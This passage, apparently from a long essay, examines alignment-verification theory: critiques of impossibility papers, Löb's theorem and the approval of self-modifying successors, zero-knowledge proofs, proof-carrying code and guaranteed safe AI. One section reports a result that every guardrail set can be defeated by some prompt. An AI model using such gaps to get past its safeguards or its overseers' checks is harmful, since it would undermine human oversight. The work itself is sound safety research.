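Halting alone doesn't make safety decidable, however. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, has a stronger title than its argument supports. For example, a program could receive a whole number n, simulate e for n steps, and issue a forbidden command if e has finished by then, or output 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on all of them only if e never finishes, which no general method can determine. A fixed limit on the length of the inputs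 or on the number of steps makes the exhaustive check possible. The 2024 version also states that forced halting only makes the question decidable and doesn't make the system aligned.

### Sound, complete and fast

Deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so, as Agarwal notes, Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The obstacle is the cost of checking. Agarwal presents it as a trilemma: a verifier of alignment can't be sound, complete and tractable, where tractable means that its running time is polynomial in the number of parameters. Any two are possible:

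- Reluplex is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but can take exponential time.
- Interval bounds are sound and fast, but leave some true claims unproved.
- A program that approves everything is complete and fast, but not sound.

Agarwal supports the trilemma with two theorems. The "semantic barrier" combines Rice's theorem with the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks. The "statistical barrier" is the argument about finitely many tests. Its example is a classifier that outputs 1 when x is greater than θ and counts as aligned when θ is at most 0.05. Some misaligned system passes the same tests as an aligned one, so a sound verifier has to reject both. This holds only for verifiers that can't read θ, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the whole system.

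Even a verifier that can only query the classifier does better on this example than the theorem suggests. It can ask for the output at x = 0.05, where 1 means that θ is below 0.05 and the classifier is aligned, and 0 means that θ is 0.05 or more. One query therefore settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. Agarwal proves that n queries must leave a range of aligned classifiers at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide without approval, but the proof places the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the queries are fixed, whereas a developer normally knows the specification before testing. The limit does hold when the verifier can only query and knows nothing about the system's structure, because the system could then misbehave on any single untested input.

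Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, meaning that every NP-complete problem had a fast solution. But in that case, a verifier that reads the weights of a ReLU network could be sound, complete and fast for the properties that the NP-completeness result covers. The two barriers are therefore not independent for such verifiers. The trilemma still holds if P and NP differ, because the semantic barrier alone then implies it.

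In an experiment accompanying the theorems, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Interval bounds proved this property for smaller boxes covering up to 49% of that region. For boxes covering 64% or more, the result was inconclusive, and for the full region the bounds showed only that the output is at least 0.0002.

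Agarwal presents this shortfall as confirmation of the statistical barrier, but that theorem doesn't apply to interval bounds because they don't query the network. The claim about the full region may also be false. The network was right on 95% of a grid of test points. If any of the errors lay inside the region, no sound verifier could have certified the claim, and the failure to certify it doesn't show that the method is incomplete.

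A complete method could settle the question quickly. Each ReLU unit switches between zero and positive output along a straight line in the square of inputs, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most

1 + 32 + (32 × 31)/2 = 529

pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest output occurs at a corner of some piece, and a computer can check all the corners almost instantly.

Hardness theorems concern the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites Agarwal's results to support the view that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but adds that the results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. For example, engineers have used model checking, in which a program tests a finite model of a system against a specification, on hardware and software for decades, even though for one standard specification language it is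 PSPACE-complete and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Three tools also settled every instance for the ACAS Xu networks in 2026. Agarwal's theorem gives no reason to expect the same success with large language models, but it doesn't rule it out for a particular one.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers both fixed systems and systems that modify themselves. For fixed systems, Gumbau Mezquita responds to the proposal to restrict AI to finite machines that halt, arguing that exhaustive search can check a single finite machine but not all possible finite hardware configurations at once. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can decide whether an arbitrary statement of first-order logic is true in every finite structure.

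A developer rarely needs a certificate for every possible size of machine. If there is a maximum size, the number of configurations is finite and Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't apply. Even without a maximum, the theorem, like Rice's, rules out only a general procedure, so a proof about a specific system can still cover every size. For example, the tank proof works for every capacity N of at least 2 litres if the controller opens the inlet only when the level is N − 2 or below, because the next level is then at most N − 2 + 2 = N.

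The paper makes a smaller error about running time. It states that if P differs from PSPACE (the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), some specifications cannot be verified in less than exponential time. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and some running times fall between polynomial and exponential.

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule Φ that turns the code of any program into the code of its next version. The main theorem is that, for certain rules, no program can decide for every starting program whether the change preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because "Φ preserves the safety status" is itself a non-trivial semantic property. The proof requires that the new version's behaviour depend only on the old version's behaviour. A system that edits its own source code may not meet this condition, because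 two programs that behave the same but have different code can turn into programs that behave differently.

The paper concludes from this theorem that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after the next change. That doesn't follow, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, "safe" means that a program finishes on every input, and Φ produces a program that copies the old answer on input 0 and never finishes on any other input. The new version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "safety will be lost" is right about every safe program. The undecidable part is whether the old version was safe, but the paper's conclusion is only about systems already known to be safe.

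For other rules, the conclusion is correct. Suppose a program is safe if it never gives a forbidden answer to an even number, and Φ makes the new version answer n as the old one answered n + 1. The new version's safety then depends on the old version's answers to odd numbers. The old version can be safe whatever those answers are, and no algorithm can determine in general whether they are acceptable.

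The paper also claims that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification. A simple counterexample is a system that can propose new versions of itself indefinitely, but installs one only if a fixed, sound proof checker, outside the part that changes, verifies a proof that the new version meets the specification. If the initial version meets the specification, so does every later one, even if no two behave alike. The checker will reject some safe versions because they lack a proof. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply to systems limited to a fixed set of permitted changes, which would have less capacity for self-improvement.

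A proof checker can be a short, fixed program, however capable the system that produced the proof. This contradicts the paper's claim that a supervisor must be at least as expressive as the system it audits, which would require an endless chain of supervisors. The paper also claims that some sequence of versions can deceive any honest verifier forever, but it proves this only for verifiers that look at finitely many outputs of each version, whereas a proof checker checks proofs about the code.

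### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) draws the most sweeping conclusions of these papers. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules of good behaviour, but that making a learned system safe would require examples that only such a list could supply. Safe machine learning would then be a logical contradiction. But a specification doesn't have to list cases. For example, "the level in the tank never passes 10 litres" covers every run in one line. Nobody has a specification like this for "avoid harm", which is a serious problem but not a logical contradiction.

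One of Yao's theorems concerns how hard it is to verify that a system is safe. Given a logical formula with m variables, one can build a system that behaves safely on exactly those m-bit inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true. Determining whether it is always true is coNP-complete, so a fast method is as unlikely as for NP-complete problems. If the formula is ever false, the system fails on at least one of its 2^m inputs, so the result also applies to verifiers that tolerate failures on a share of inputs below 2^−m.

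The standard for high-stakes applications, at most one failure in a billion, falls within this intractable range only if m is at most 29, because the range lies below 2^−m, which shrinks as m grows. Yao argues the opposite, that the standard falls within the range for any sufficiently complex system. Even 29-bit inputs have only about 537 million possible values, few enough to test one by one. For longer inputs, about 3 billion independent tests without a failure would support the standard with 95% confidence, if the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. The theorem doesn't rule this out, though so much testing may be impractical and is weaker than a proof.

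Another theorem is that the safe parameter settings of a ReLU network have measure zero, so a random choice would almost never be safe. Safe means that a certain safety margin is at least ε. The proof uses the claim that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can always push the margin below ε. But it also assumes that the margin changes continuously, so a network whose margin is well above ε stays safe under small enough changes.

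A network with one parameter shows the error. Let the output be ReLU(w·x) for x between 0 and 1, and call it safe if it never exceeds 1. Every w up to 1 is safe, so the safe set has positive measure. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the safety threshold of 1%. A safe set of measure zero would have yielded none.

According to another theorem, training almost never reaches a safe policy. But the proof uses an axiom that the set of safe policies is too thin for a training path to meet, so the conclusion does little more than restate that axiom.

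### What the theorems change in practice

An impossibility theorem can change a decision even if it provides no tool to use. Rice's theorem, for example, shows that a universal verifier cannot be built, so a funder who had given such a project some chance of success should spend the money elsewhere. The theorem matters much less to a funder considering a verifier for one family of networks, because it doesn't cover that project.

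Impossibility theorems can help a regulator choose an approval rule. Because no program can approve every safe system and no others for arbitrary software, the regulator can instead approve a system if its developer supplies a safety proof that an automated checker accepts. This rule gives developers a reason to choose designs they can prove safe, such as systems with short inputs, fixed step limits or an invariant that every operation preserves. Some safe systems will not be approved, and the regulator has to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

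Agarwal proposes that developers who offer weaker evidence state which of the three properties they have given up, which inputs the claim covers and what it leaves out. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal points out that this figure came from an internal set of prompts and puts no bound on behaviour on other prompts. A buyer whose users write very different prompts should give the figure less weight.

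According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) proves that for every finite set of guardrails on an AI system, some prompt defeats it, but gives no method for finding that prompt.

Suppose a successful attack would cost an operator 100, and a recovery plan costing 10 would reduce the loss to 30. The plan saves 70 if an attack succeeds, so it is worth buying if the chance of a successful attack is above 10/70, or about 14%. An operator who sees a 20% chance that a failing prompt exists, and a 50% chance that attackers find it if it does, estimates the risk at 10% and declines. Accepting the theorem raises the chance that a failing prompt exists to 100% and the risk to 50%, so the operator should now buy the plan. But if attackers had only a 10% chance of finding the prompt, the risk would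 rise from 2% to 10%, and the operator should still decline.

The theorem determines only the chance that a failing prompt exists, not how hard that prompt is to find or how much damage it does. To address these, Vassilev recommends constant testing and updating, so that finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have, and preparing to limit the damage when an exploit succeeds.

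## Acting on a proof one has not seen

An operator who accepts Vassilev's theorem can prepare for an attack without knowing which prompt will succeed. Similarly, a regulator could act on a safety proof without seeing it. Suppose a developer says that a proof of a system's safety exists but won't release the proof, perhaps because it would reveal the model's weights. A regulator who believes the developer and trusts the proof system has almost as much reason to approve the AI system as someone who has the proof. However, the regulator cannot check that the theorem is the one they asked for, or recheck the proof if someone finds a bug in the checker.

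An AI agent that acts only on what it can prove is much worse off without the file, because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic or standard set theory. Write Proof(p, P) for "the file p is a proof of P in T". A short program can check this for any particular p and P. Write □P for "P has a proof in T", which is the existence claim

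∃p Proof(p, P).

People who use T believe □P → P for every statement P, meaning that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T itself can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can already prove.

The derivation uses three facts about □. If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because T can reproduce the calculation that checks the proof. T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of B. T also proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact formalized in T.

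Suppose T proves □P → P. Gödel's method for writing self-referring sentences provides a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. L means roughly "if this sentence has a proof, then P".

1. If L has a proof, so does □L → P, because T proves the two equivalent. So T proves □L → □(□L → P).
2. By the second fact, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
3. By the third fact, □L implies □□L, so T proves □L → □P.
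4. The assumption was □P → P, so T proves □L → P.
5. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and by the first fact it proves □L.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give P.

If P is 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T does not prove 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T could prove this only if it also proved 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

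Every step of the derivation is valid in constructive logic, so an agent can't avoid the theorem by giving up excluded middle.

### Having the proof and knowing that there is one

For any particular file p, T does prove

Proof(p, P) → P.

There are two cases, and a finite calculation determines which one applies. If p is a proof of P, then T proves P and therefore the implication. If p isn't a proof of P, then T proves that it isn't, and the implication holds trivially. But unless T proves P, it can't prove the same thing for all files at once:

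∀p (Proof(p, P) → P).

This statement is equivalent to □P → P. For example, when P is 0 = 1, T can prove of each individual file that it isn't a proof of 0 = 1, but it can't prove that no file is a proof of 0 = 1.

An agent that reasons in T can infer a claim from a proof of it, but generally can't infer the claim just from the statement that a proof exists. This is the best formal support for the strong thesis.

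The Logic of Proofs makes the difference explicit. In 1933, Gödel proposed a logic of provability whose axioms include □F → F. That axiom fails if □F means "F has a proof in T", by Löb's theorem. As Artemov (2012), in *On Two Models of Provability*, explains, two separate logics came out of this. One, called GL, contains the laws that □ obeys when it stands for provability in a formal system, including Löb's theorem. The other is Gödel's original logic with an explicit counterpart, the Logic of Proofs, which replaces □F with t:F, read "t is a proof of F". Its axioms include:

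- t:F → F
- s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G), where s·t is the proof made by joining s and t
- t:F → !t:(t:F), where !t is a proof that t proves F

The first axiom is acceptable here because t stands for a particular proof each time someone applies the logic to arithmetic. Artemov proved in 1995 that every theorem of Gödel's logic becomes a theorem of the Logic of Proofs when suitable proof terms replace its boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* describes the box as the implicit form of such a statement and the proof term as its explicit form.

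*Explicit provability and constructive semantics* (2001) shows that the Logic of Proofs also gives an exact version of the Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov reading of constructive logic, using classical proofs. The proof t can rely on excluded middle, and t:F → F still holds. An agent that needs to have the proof therefore doesn't need it to be constructive.

The agent can also sometimes find the missing file. If T proves outright that a proof of P exists, and T proves no false statements of this kind, the agent will eventually find one by trying every file, as in the search for a controller with a safety proof. The agent cannot search this way when it has to reason in advance about whatever proofs another system might find.

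### Approving a successor

An agent that builds or becomes a more capable version of itself has to act on proofs it has not seen. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains this with the "Vingean principle". If the agent could predict its successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to reason about the successor in general terms, and can't have seen the proofs the successor will rely on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the resulting problem in 2013, in the paper announced by *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent is one that approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which can then do the same.

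*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyses an agent that has a default action for every situation, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component may suggest a different action, but it must supply a proof in the formal theory T that the expected result is at least as good as the default's. The agent checks the proof and acts on the suggestion only if the proof is valid. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can see that this agent does at least as well as its defaults.

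Suppose the suggested action is installing a successor of the same design. The agent can read the successor's code and prove that it will either take the default action or have a proof that its chosen action is at least as good as the default. To conclude that the chosen action *is* at least as good, the agent needs □P → P for every such claim, including claims it has not proved. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) makes the same distinction between approving one judgement by another agent and affirming every judgement that agent might make.

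The problem arises even in the tank example. Suppose the successor keeps the inlet shut unless it finds a proof in T that the level plus 2 is at most 10. At level 8, the parent can prove this itself. At level 9, the claim is false, so the parent has to show that the successor will never find a proof of it. T proves that 9 + 2 is more than 10, so a proof that it is at most 10 would make T inconsistent. To rule out such a proof, the parent would have to prove in T that T is consistent.

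For the tank, the successor can easily solve the problem by doing the addition instead of looking for a proof. That doesn't work for a claim such as "this action never leads to a forbidden state", because the claim covers an unlimited future and no finite calculation of this kind can confirm it.

Suppose instead that parent and successor both reason in one system with an added axiom that the system's own proofs are trustworthy. This is worse, because by Löb's theorem the system would prove every claim the axiom covers. Fallenstein and Soares point out that their agent could then prove that every action is at least as good as the default. In the tank example, it could prove that opening the inlet at level 9 is safe.

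They also describe a failure, the "procrastination paradox", that doesn't depend on the details of formal proof. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed, so it concludes that waiting is fine. It reasons this way at every step and never presses the button. The paradox arises whenever an agent trusts its future reasoning too much. An agent that uses standard set theory without the extra axiom can't justify waiting, so it presses the button at once.

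MIRI concedes in its summary that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares think the problem matters anyway, because a self-improving AI would probably use formal logic when it needed very high confidence in a property of its successor's code.

### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest method is to have each agent trust a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in T₀ and can't approve another by this argument. The designer can start with a larger number, but has to choose it in advance.

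Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true statements, in which each system proves that the next is right about one class of claims. These have the form ∀l A(k, l), with A decidable, such as "at every time l, the AI has not destroyed the world". This is the same kind of universal claim for which excluded middle adds nothing. "Someone will press the button at some step" is an existence claim and falls outside the class, so this limited trust doesn't justify putting off the task forever. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on open problems, a scheme of this kind called Marcello's Waterfall is subject to the paradox because it lets an agent postpone its goal indefinitely, but a modified version isn't.

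Another option is to assume more mathematics. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented the principle "if P has a proof, then P" in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. They assume that a certain very large infinite set exists, and use it to build a model of HOL4's logic inside that same logic. Everything provable in the logic is true in the model, and they ensure that P means the same thing inside and outside the model. Extending this to systems that replace themselves requires an infinite hierarchy of such sets. Someone who acts on the result has to accept an assumption stronger than the logic in which P was proved.

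*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules of reasoning instead. The usual logics of knowledge and belief in game theory and computer science become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referring sentences like L. The paper presents two logics that avoid this inconsistency and are meant to remain a defensible model of human knowledge and belief.

A real successor has limited time, so its proofs could be limited to N characters. For a fixed N there are only finitely many files, so T can prove "if P has a proof of at most N characters, then P" by checking them all. For a limit of 1,000 characters such a proof would be impractically long, but Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that much shorter ones exist, whose length grows only polynomially in N. A parent can therefore, in principle, approve a successor with a fixed limit, though the proof it needs gets longer as the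 limit rises.

A version of Löb's theorem still holds under a limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves one for agents with limited memory and processing speed. Roughly, suppose that the limit grows fast enough with a number k, and that T proves with a single argument, for all large k, that if P(k) has a proof within the limit, then P(k) is true. Then T proves P(k) for all large k.

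Critch uses the theorem to get programs to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose that two programs can read each other's code, and that each cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Let C be the statement that both cooperate. If C has a short enough proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so T proves "if C has a short proof, then C". The bounded theorem then implies that T proves C, and with a large enough limit on proof length, the programs find the proof and cooperate. In earlier schemes, each program checked that the other was identical to itself, so even a trivial difference in the code prevented cooperation.

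An agent without a proof can also use probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it finds more proofs. It sets the probabilities like market prices, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. In the long run, its estimate of a quantity today matches the estimate it predicts it will give on a chosen later day, so if it predicts a high estimate for tomorrow, it already gives a high one today.

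The algorithm's self-trust is also conditional on its later beliefs. For example, on the assumption that it will later give a claim a probability above 95%, it already gives that claim a probability of about 95% or more. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that this holds only when the algorithm refers to its later probabilities with limited precision. These properties hold in the limit, and the theorems don't give a day by which the errors are small. An operator relying on them would have the same difficulty as with the Bayesian guardrail that is reliable after an unknown number N of observations. Using probabilities doesn't automatically prevent procrastination, either, since an earlier probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues had the same flaw.

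In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility using updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

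This proof is short because the agent has already chosen every later action, so it avoids the hard part, trusting a successor whose actions it can't predict. Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying" for this reason and turn to a version in which the agent chooses one action at a time. That agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press green with probability q, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q). When q is below 1/3, it prefers red and so has a reason to rewrite itself.

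The theorem for this version assumes that such failures don't occur, which is close to assuming that the agent's decisions deserve trust. Demski and colleagues then look for weaker assumptions, and they describe all their results as sketches. Their theorems also address only stability, and an agent with a harmful goal would have no more reason to change itself than one with a good goal.

### Convincing an outsider that a proof exists

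A person outside the system can believe that T is consistent without proving it in T, and may therefore know things that an agent confined to T can't establish. Panigrahy and Sharan argue in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning are incompatible under strict definitions. They call an AI accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.

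Melo and colleagues use a program that does the opposite of whatever verdict is given on it. A similar program stops if the AI answers that it will never finish, and otherwise runs forever. Either answer would be wrong, so an accurate AI declines to answer, and the program runs forever. Someone who trusts the AI's accuracy can work out that the program never finishes, but the AI can't say so without making it false.

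A regulator who trusts T therefore needs only good evidence that a proof exists. Usually this evidence is a written certificate, which *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares to reading a proof in a book, with no chance to ask questions. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier, which asks it randomly chosen questions. The verifier must be very likely to accept a true claim from an honest prover and very unlikely to accept a false claim, whatever the prover does.

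Some interactive proofs are also zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. One such protocol concerns two public graphs on the same four points:

- A has the edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4.
- B has the edges 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3.

The claim is that B is A with its points renumbered. The prover knows a witness, which is to change 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 3 to 1 and 4 to 3, but wants to keep it secret. Each round goes as follows:

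1. The prover renumbers A at random and sends the result, C. Changing 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 4 and 4 to 2, for instance, gives a C with the edges 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2.
2. The verifier flips a coin and asks for the renumbering that turns A into C, or the one that turns B into C.
3. The prover answers. For A, the answer is the random renumbering from step 1. For B, the prover combines it with the secret one and answers that 1 becomes 4, 2 becomes 3, 3 becomes 2 and 4 becomes 1.
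4. The verifier checks the answer against the edges.

If the claim were false, no C could be a renumbering of both A and B. A cheating prover could prepare for one question but not both, and would fail at least half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance of passing them all is at most

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576,

or slightly less than one in a million. If a verifier initially gave the claim a probability of only 1%, 20 successful rounds would raise the odds to at least 10,000 to 1 in its favour.

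The verifier learns nothing about the secret because they could have produced the same kind of record alone, by flipping the coin first and then renumbering whichever graph it selected. At the same time, a prover who could answer both questions about the same C could combine the answers into a renumbering from A to B. So passing reliably also shows that the prover is able to produce a witness. (With four points anyone can find one, and computers are good at this problem even for most large graphs, so practical systems use harder ones.)

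The protocol catches a false claim at least half the time in every round, so seven successful rounds shift the odds in the claim's favour by a factor of at least 128. In tests of a language model, it took 915 prompts without a harmful answer to shift the odds by a factor of 100 in favour of a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, because a model with either rate seldom gives a harmful answer. The verifier also supplies the protocol's randomness, so the protocol's calculation needs no assumption about which questions users will ask.

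Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in the 1980s that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, every claim with a short, checkable certificate has a zero-knowledge proof. One such claim is that there is a Lean proof of at most a million characters that a particular network meets a particular specification. In principle, a developer could convince a regulator that this Lean proof exists without revealing it or the network's weights. The regulator would still need to know that the network in the proof is the one the developer runs.

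*A logic of interactive proofs* (2021) describes the exchange between prover and verifier in a notation like Artemov's. If the prover has a proof t of some claim, the verifier almost certainly ends up with a justification for □, the statement that the prover knows the claim, but does not receive t itself. A regulator who accepts such a protocol acts on the claim that a proof exists without seeing the proof, and can calculate the risk of doing so.

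Interaction also lets a weak verifier check more. *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts Adi Shamir's proof that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. That class includes model-checking problems that nobody expects to have short written certificates in every case. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker that uses interactive certification. Some more efficient protocols, called argument systems, are reliable only against provers with limited computing power, so they are a weaker basis for trust if the prover is an AI whose abilities nobody has measured well.

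All these calculations assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead considers a person who reviews a model's answer and may make mistakes. If the person overlooks a failed check 20% of the time, independently in each round, a cheating prover passes a round with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The chance of passing 20 rounds is 0.6^20, or about one in 27,000. But if there is a 20% chance that the person misunderstands the check and overlooks every failure, the prover's chance of passing every round stays above 20% however many rounds there are.

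### Answers and programs that carry their proofs

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum apply interactive proofs to the answers of a trained model. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), their self-proving models demonstrate the correctness of their outputs to a fixed verifier. This hand-written verifier checks each answer at the time of use.

For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 returns 53, along with the equation 53 = 212 − 159. The verifier confirms that 53 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor is greater than 53. The verifier can check the answer without any information about the model's weights or training.

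The verifier is guaranteed to reject wrong answers on every input, with high probability if the protocol is random, even if the model's messages are designed to deceive it. The rate at which the model gives a correct answer and proves it is only an average over a particular distribution of inputs, and may be much lower on other inputs. A user who can discard unproved answers can therefore act on the rest without a theorem about the model as a whole. This requires a definition of correctness that a program can check. *Neural Interactive Proofs* trains the verifier instead of writing it by hand, which could extend the method to tasks without such a definition, but a trained verifier can be wrong.

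In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in the 1990s, the supplier of a program sends it with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety policy. The recipient publishes the policy, such as "the program reads only the memory assigned to it". The recipient's computer then derives a logical statement from the program's code which, if true, means that the program obeys the policy. The supplier must prove that statement, and the recipient runs the program only if the proof passes a simple checker. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the policy. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed using this method for AI systems.

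Unlike the verifier in the graph protocol, the recipient has the proof and can check it again with a different program or give it to a court. The record of a zero-knowledge exchange convinces only the person who flipped the coins, since anyone could have forged it. Developers can replace the coins with the output of a hash function to produce a file that others can check, but the file's reliability then depends on the hash function.

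Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies the proof-carrying approach to programs that modify themselves. A language model, a person or a search program proposes a change together with a proof, and a small trusted checker decides whether to admit it. Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and each change must preserve the meaning of existing programs. The checker admits a change that makes the previously meaningless expression (2 3 4) multiply its numbers to give 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

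Such a checker does not obviously remove the problem of trusting a successor. In *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a forum exchange, one participant proposes requiring a safety proof for every modification, and accepts that this would exclude some safe ones. Another replies that MIRI's work starts from this idea, and that the Löbian obstacle is unrelated to the excluded modifications.

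The checker works well when the proof covers the new version's behaviour directly, as with a controller that opens the inlet only at level 8 or below. If the new version will choose its actions by finding its own proofs, the accompanying proof has to cover proofs that nobody has written yet, and Löb's theorem applies again. Engineers can keep the checker fixed and vouch for its logic from outside. Amin's design also allows changes to the admission rules if the level above approves them. Amin lists the proof theory of repeating such steps as an open question.

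## Guaranteed safe AI and the demand for explicit certificates

Amin's checker admits a change to a program only if it comes with a valid proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want a similar rule for powerful AI systems. In the methods they call guaranteed safe AI, a verifier has to show that an AI's behaviour meets a safety specification in a mathematical model of the world. But the verifier doesn't always have to produce a proof, and some guarantees that fit their definition would not help an operator decide whether to switch a system on today.

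### Which parts must be explicit

A world model takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because designers can assign probabilities to some unknowns but not others. For example, they might know from records how often a pump jams, but know only that it delivers between 1 and 2 litres per step. A cautious verifier checks the specification against every distribution in the set.

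The specification scores the system from 0 to 1. Because the score is capped at 1, the system can satisfy the specification completely, and it then gains nothing from further optimization.

The specification and the world model have to be explicit, because regulators and the public can't challenge assumptions that nobody has written down. The AI itself can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues don't restrict how developers build it, as long as the verifier can check its behaviour or its individual outputs.

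They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
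| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly filled templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated attacks using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Attacks that also use internal states |
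| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure, possibly zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

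The definition includes asymptotic guarantees, which begin at level 6 of the verifier scale, but Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require level 8 or above. The same gap made the Bayesian guardrail with an unknown N hard to use. At level 6, an operator knows that enough testing would reach every input but not how much more is needed, whereas at level 8 the operator can calculate how much of the state space the tests have missed and decide whether to continue.

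Level 10 adds little when the proof is formal. Checking a proof is so much easier than finding one that a few hundred lines of code can check it, so people need to understand only the checker. The certificate has to be explicit, but it can be a million lines long.

All of these guarantees are relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for errors in it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 95% for 50 steps but only 37% for 1,000. An operator could therefore authorise the system for 50 steps and require a new verification before it continues. Justifying the value of ε is the hard part, because it doesn't come from the proof.

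### Hardware that demands a proof

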